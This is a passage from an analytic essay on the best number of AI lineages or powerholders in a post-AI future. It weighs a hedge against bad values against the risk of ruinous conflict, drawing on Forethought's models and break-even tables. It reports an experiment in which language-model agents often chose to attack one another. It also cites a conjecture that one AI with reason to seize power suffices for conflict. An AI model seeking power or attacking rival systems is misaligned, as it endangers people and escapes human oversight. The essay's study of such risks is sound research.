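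Harm is a bigger problem for the hedge. As the section on threats showed, a few executed threats can outweigh everything good on a view that limits how much good can count and adds up the bad separately. So the views that give a peaceful tenth a high value often give conflict a large negative value. A reader who moves down a row in the table because they hold such a view may also have to move to the right.

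A view can avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit. Forethought also finds that implausible. If a million galaxies of good exactly cancelled a million galaxies of bad, adding one happy civilisation around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into one close to the best possible.

Trade can bend the curve even if the right values are linear. Suppose good lineages hold 10 percent of the power, rivals that want the same distant galaxies hold another 10 percent, and the rest care only about what is nearby. Through trade, the good lineages might end up with about half of the distant galaxies, so their 10 percent of the power would be worth about 0.5. The break-even chance of conflict would then be 80 percent if conflict leaves nothing, 27 percent if it is worth −1, and 4 percent if it is worth −10. This seems to me the stronger reason to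 expect a curve because it requires no unusual moral view, though it requires most of the other lineages to be easily satisfied.

Someone unsure which view is right might use the averaged row. That row assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is equally large on the linear and square-root views. Forethought points out that this assumption is arbitrary, and argues that the more plausible ways of comparing such views give more weight to the unlimited, linear one. If so, the break-even chances are lower than the averaged row suggests.

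### How the risk grows with numbers

A population of n lineages contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair has an independent 1 percent chance of a ruinous war, three lineages, which form three pairs, stay at peace with probability 0.99³, or 97 percent. Ten lineages form 45 pairs and stay at peace with probability 64 percent. Their 36 percent risk of war is well below the square-root limit if conflict leaves nothing, but more than twice the limit if conflict is worth −1.

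The 1 percent risk for each pair must also cover the whole time the lineages coexist. If it is instead the risk per century, three lineages have a 74 percent chance of ten peaceful centuries and ten lineages have about a 1 percent chance. For the hedge to last, the risk must therefore keep falling, for example because defence becomes easier or treaties become more reliable.

The risks of war in different pairs of lineages are unlikely to be independent. With 45 pairs at 1 percent each, the chance of at least one war could be anything from 1 percent, if all the wars would break out together, to 45 percent, if no two would coincide. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites research showing that wars between states are concentrated in particular pairs, and that alliances and borders spread them. Because wars are concentrated, an extra lineage adds little risk unless it has a serious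 quarrel with another. Because they spread, separate outbreaks are rarer but each war is larger. If a war stays between two lineages, each of ten lineages has about a 9 percent chance of being in one, and the others still serve as a hedge.

An experiment with language models in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) suggests another pattern. In each round, AI agents chose whether to attack or do nothing. An agent's outcomes, from best to worst, were attacking while the others did nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Any attack ended the game. Otherwise it stopped after ten rounds, a limit the agents were not told about. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each played 20 games of every version, apparently with one model playing all sides.

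War broke out in 65 percent of games with two agents and 81.3 percent of games with three. If each pair had an independent 65 percent chance of war, three agents would fight in about 96 percent of games. If each agent instead decided independently whether to attack, the two-agent result would imply that each held back about 59 percent of the time, and three agents would fight in about 79 percent of games. The risk therefore grew roughly with the number of agents, not the number of pairs. The match is only approximate because the results combine models that attacked at very different rates.

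That pattern fits the conjecture in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* that a single AI with reason to seize power is enough to cause conflict. It also implies a higher chance of peace in large populations than the pairwise calculation does. If each of ten lineages has an independent 1 percent chance of starting a war, the probability of peace is 90 percent, compared with 64 percent under the pairwise calculation.

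Chupilkin also let two agents send each other non-binding public messages. War fell from 65 to 42.5 percent of games, a larger change than adding a third agent had caused. When the two agents knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. At least in this simple game, these conditions mattered more than whether there were two or three agents.

### Forethought's estimate of the best number

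Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) is the most explicit attempt to find the best amount of diversity. It concerns people who hold power after AI has transformed the economy. It assumes that the correct values are linear and that any two powerholders differ about as much as two randomly chosen humans. From four simple models, it concludes that the best number of powerholders is between about 10,000 and 1,000,000.

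The first model divides powerholders into three types. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" also want as much of the universe as possible, but for an incompatible use, such as making copies of themselves or leaving space untouched. "Easygoers" want little beyond the Milky Way and its neighbours. If the powerholders auction space, the easygoers bid up the nearby galaxies, while bodhisattvas and rivals buy the distant ones cheaply. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals of equal wealth, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value.

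If a fraction g of people are bodhisattvas and a fraction r are rivals, N powerholders achieve on average

[g/(g + r)] × [1 − (1 − g − r)^N].

The term in the second pair of brackets is the chance that at least one bodhisattva or rival is present. If each type makes up 1 in 10,000 powerholders, a single powerholder achieves 0.0001 of the possible value on average, 1,000 achieve about 0.09, and 10,000 achieve about 0.43. Beyond that, the average levels off at 0.5 because extra powerholders are as likely to be rivals as bodhisattvas.

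Nobody knows g. Forethought multiplies guesses for three requirements: a strong commitment to doing good (0.1 to 50 percent of people), a good way of reflecting on it (10 to 50 percent of those) and the right starting intuitions (1 to 100 percent of those). The result ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4. Each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders makes the group likely to include people ten times rarer, so the benefit grows by roughly the same amount each time, up to about a million powerholders. If rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas, the benefit stops growing sooner. If more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals, a few bodhisattvas make little difference.

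The second model covers that case by assuming that everyone cares most about something private but also cares a little about a shared moral good, such as flourishing civilisations. Forethought's February 2026 essay *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy and value copies of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good. Acting alone, each person makes copies. If they all agree to make the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain.

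N people can gain from such a deal if N is at least 1/m, where m is the value of the shared good relative to the private one. Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, so the gains again grow with the number of powerholders, up to about a million. But everyone would like to keep making copies while the others contribute to the shared good. Forethought found that voluntary contracts are surprisingly bad at preventing this, and it warns against a world of millions of independent powers with no way to make anyone contribute. Without coordination, spreading power can reduce spending on the shared good, because one ruler runs out of private wants sooner than many people do.

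People might also prefer a narrower deal. A nationalist who values the nation's good 100 times as much as the universal one would rather make a deal with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people. People today also often seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, regardless of how much those causes achieve. If that habit lasts, making the shared good cheaper would not lead them to spend more on it.

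The third model concerns reflection. A lone dictator may hear only from people and AI systems that flatter him, so Forethought expects a large improvement from having 10 to 100 powerholders who can argue as equals. Beyond that, a larger group is more likely to include someone with a rare but important moral insight. Some powerholders might also ask their AI systems to make the best case for every known value system and invent millions more. If between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this, having more than 10,000 powerholders adds little.

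The last model includes "destroyers", people willing and able to ruin the future alone, perhaps by starting a wasteful race through space or by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached. In the model, the future is worth nothing if even one destroyer is present. Forethought's "wild guess" is that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers. When Forethought adds them to the model of bodhisattvas and rivals, value peaks at about 10,000 powerholders.

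The peak is easiest to explain with fixed rates. If bodhisattvas and rivals stay at 1 in 10,000 each and 1 in a million people are destroyers, the average value is about 0.01 with 100 powerholders, 0.43 with 10,000 and 0.18 with a million. A small group probably has no bodhisattva, so new members can only help. A large group almost certainly has one already, so each new member mainly adds to the chance of a destroyer.

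Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage, since the others could demand proof of good behaviour before letting anyone leave the solar system. It therefore gives this danger less weight than the benefits. Its best guess is that the ideal number is higher than the models suggest, partly because seizing power is unfair and tends to favour bad people. It is more confident in its conclusion about coups, because most of the benefit comes from moving beyond a very small group.

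### What the estimate leaves out

Forethought names conflict as a cost of diversity, but it models that cost only with the destroyer. It mentions that a powerholder might threaten vacuum decay to extort the others. It does not model two ordinary powerholders who both want a deal and fail to get one, or an extortionist who harms only what one victim cares about.

This could change the answer a great deal. Ten thousand powerholders form almost 50 million pairs. To have a 90 percent chance that no pair ever starts a ruinous war, each pair's risk would have to be below about 1 in 475 million. Modern states manage something similar because citizens live under common laws and few could start a ruinous war even if they wanted to. So the estimate makes sense for people who share a strong government, but I would not rely on it for 10,000 armed and independent powers. Forethought says its results depend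 heavily on how powerholders are governed and what their technology can do.

The assumption about how much powerholders differ is also shaky, as Forethought acknowledges. Members of a small group that seizes power together will probably resemble one another more than random humans do, in which case the model overstates their diversity. AI lineages trained on the same text by similar methods might also differ less than two random people, but lineages whose training went wrong in unusual ways might differ much more.

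The rates are guesses as well. The estimate for bodhisattvas alone spans a factor of 250,000, and the location of the peak depends on the guessed rate of destroyers. Forethought presents the models as ways to think about the costs and benefits, and they are better used for that than for picking a target number. The models also assume linear values, though, and Forethought expects the case for diversity to be stronger if value has diminishing returns.

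### A handful of lineages

The world may have three or ten powerful AI lineages rather than 10,000. The break-even calculation then has to change, because there might be no lineage with good values. Suppose each lineage has an independent 10 percent chance of having good values, all lineages have equal power, and the value of the future is proportional to the square root of the share of power held by lineages with good values. Suppose also that each pair of lineages has an independent 1 percent chance of starting a war that engulfs everyone. The table gives the average value of the future under these assumptions.

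| Lineages | Chance of peace | Value if peace were certain | Value if war leaves nothing | Value if war is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 86% | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 64% | 0.25 | 0.16 | −0.21 |

Having six lineages is best if war leaves nothing of value, and having three is best if war is worth −1. If war is worth −10, two lineages are worth 0.04, which is less than a single lineage is worth. The pattern resembles Forethought's peak at 10,000, but the best number is far smaller because a failed bargain between any two lineages now counts as a danger and good values are assumed to be fairly common. If only 1 in 10,000 lineages had good values, ten lineages would have about a 0.1 percent chance of including a good one, and neither one lineage nor ten would be worth much.

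The benefit from shared moral goods also shrinks. Five lineages can gain from funding a shared good only if each values it at least a fifth as much as its own favourite use of resources, whereas a million people could gain even if each valued it much less. The benefit from reflection depends less on large numbers, since Forethought expects much of it to come from the first few dozen independent voices.

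The risk of war depends mostly on how many parties can start one, while the hedge depends on how many independent value systems have a say. Ten lineages with identical values but separate armies would have 45 pairs that might fight over who controls what, and no protection against a shared moral mistake. In Chupilkin's game, adding an agent raised the risk of war even though the same model apparently played every side. Conversely, one lineage that faithfully served a million different people could preserve more diversity than ten lineages that each served one ruler.

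Making the lineages more alike might reduce conflict, but it also weakens the hedge. In the five-lineage case, with war worth −1, lineages that fail independently beat a single system as long as the risk of war per pair is below about 0.86 percent. If their developers make them more alike, so that half the time all five turn out the same, either all good or all bad, the risk per pair must be below about 0.44 percent. The change therefore helps only if it cuts the risk of war between them by about half.

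Nobody has measured whether differences in values would cause enough conflict to cancel the hedge. Shared values make threats less attractive and fair terms easier to agree on. But more closely related human populations have fought more wars with each other, and in the resource game run by Yao and colleagues, copies of one model clashed at least as often as different models did.
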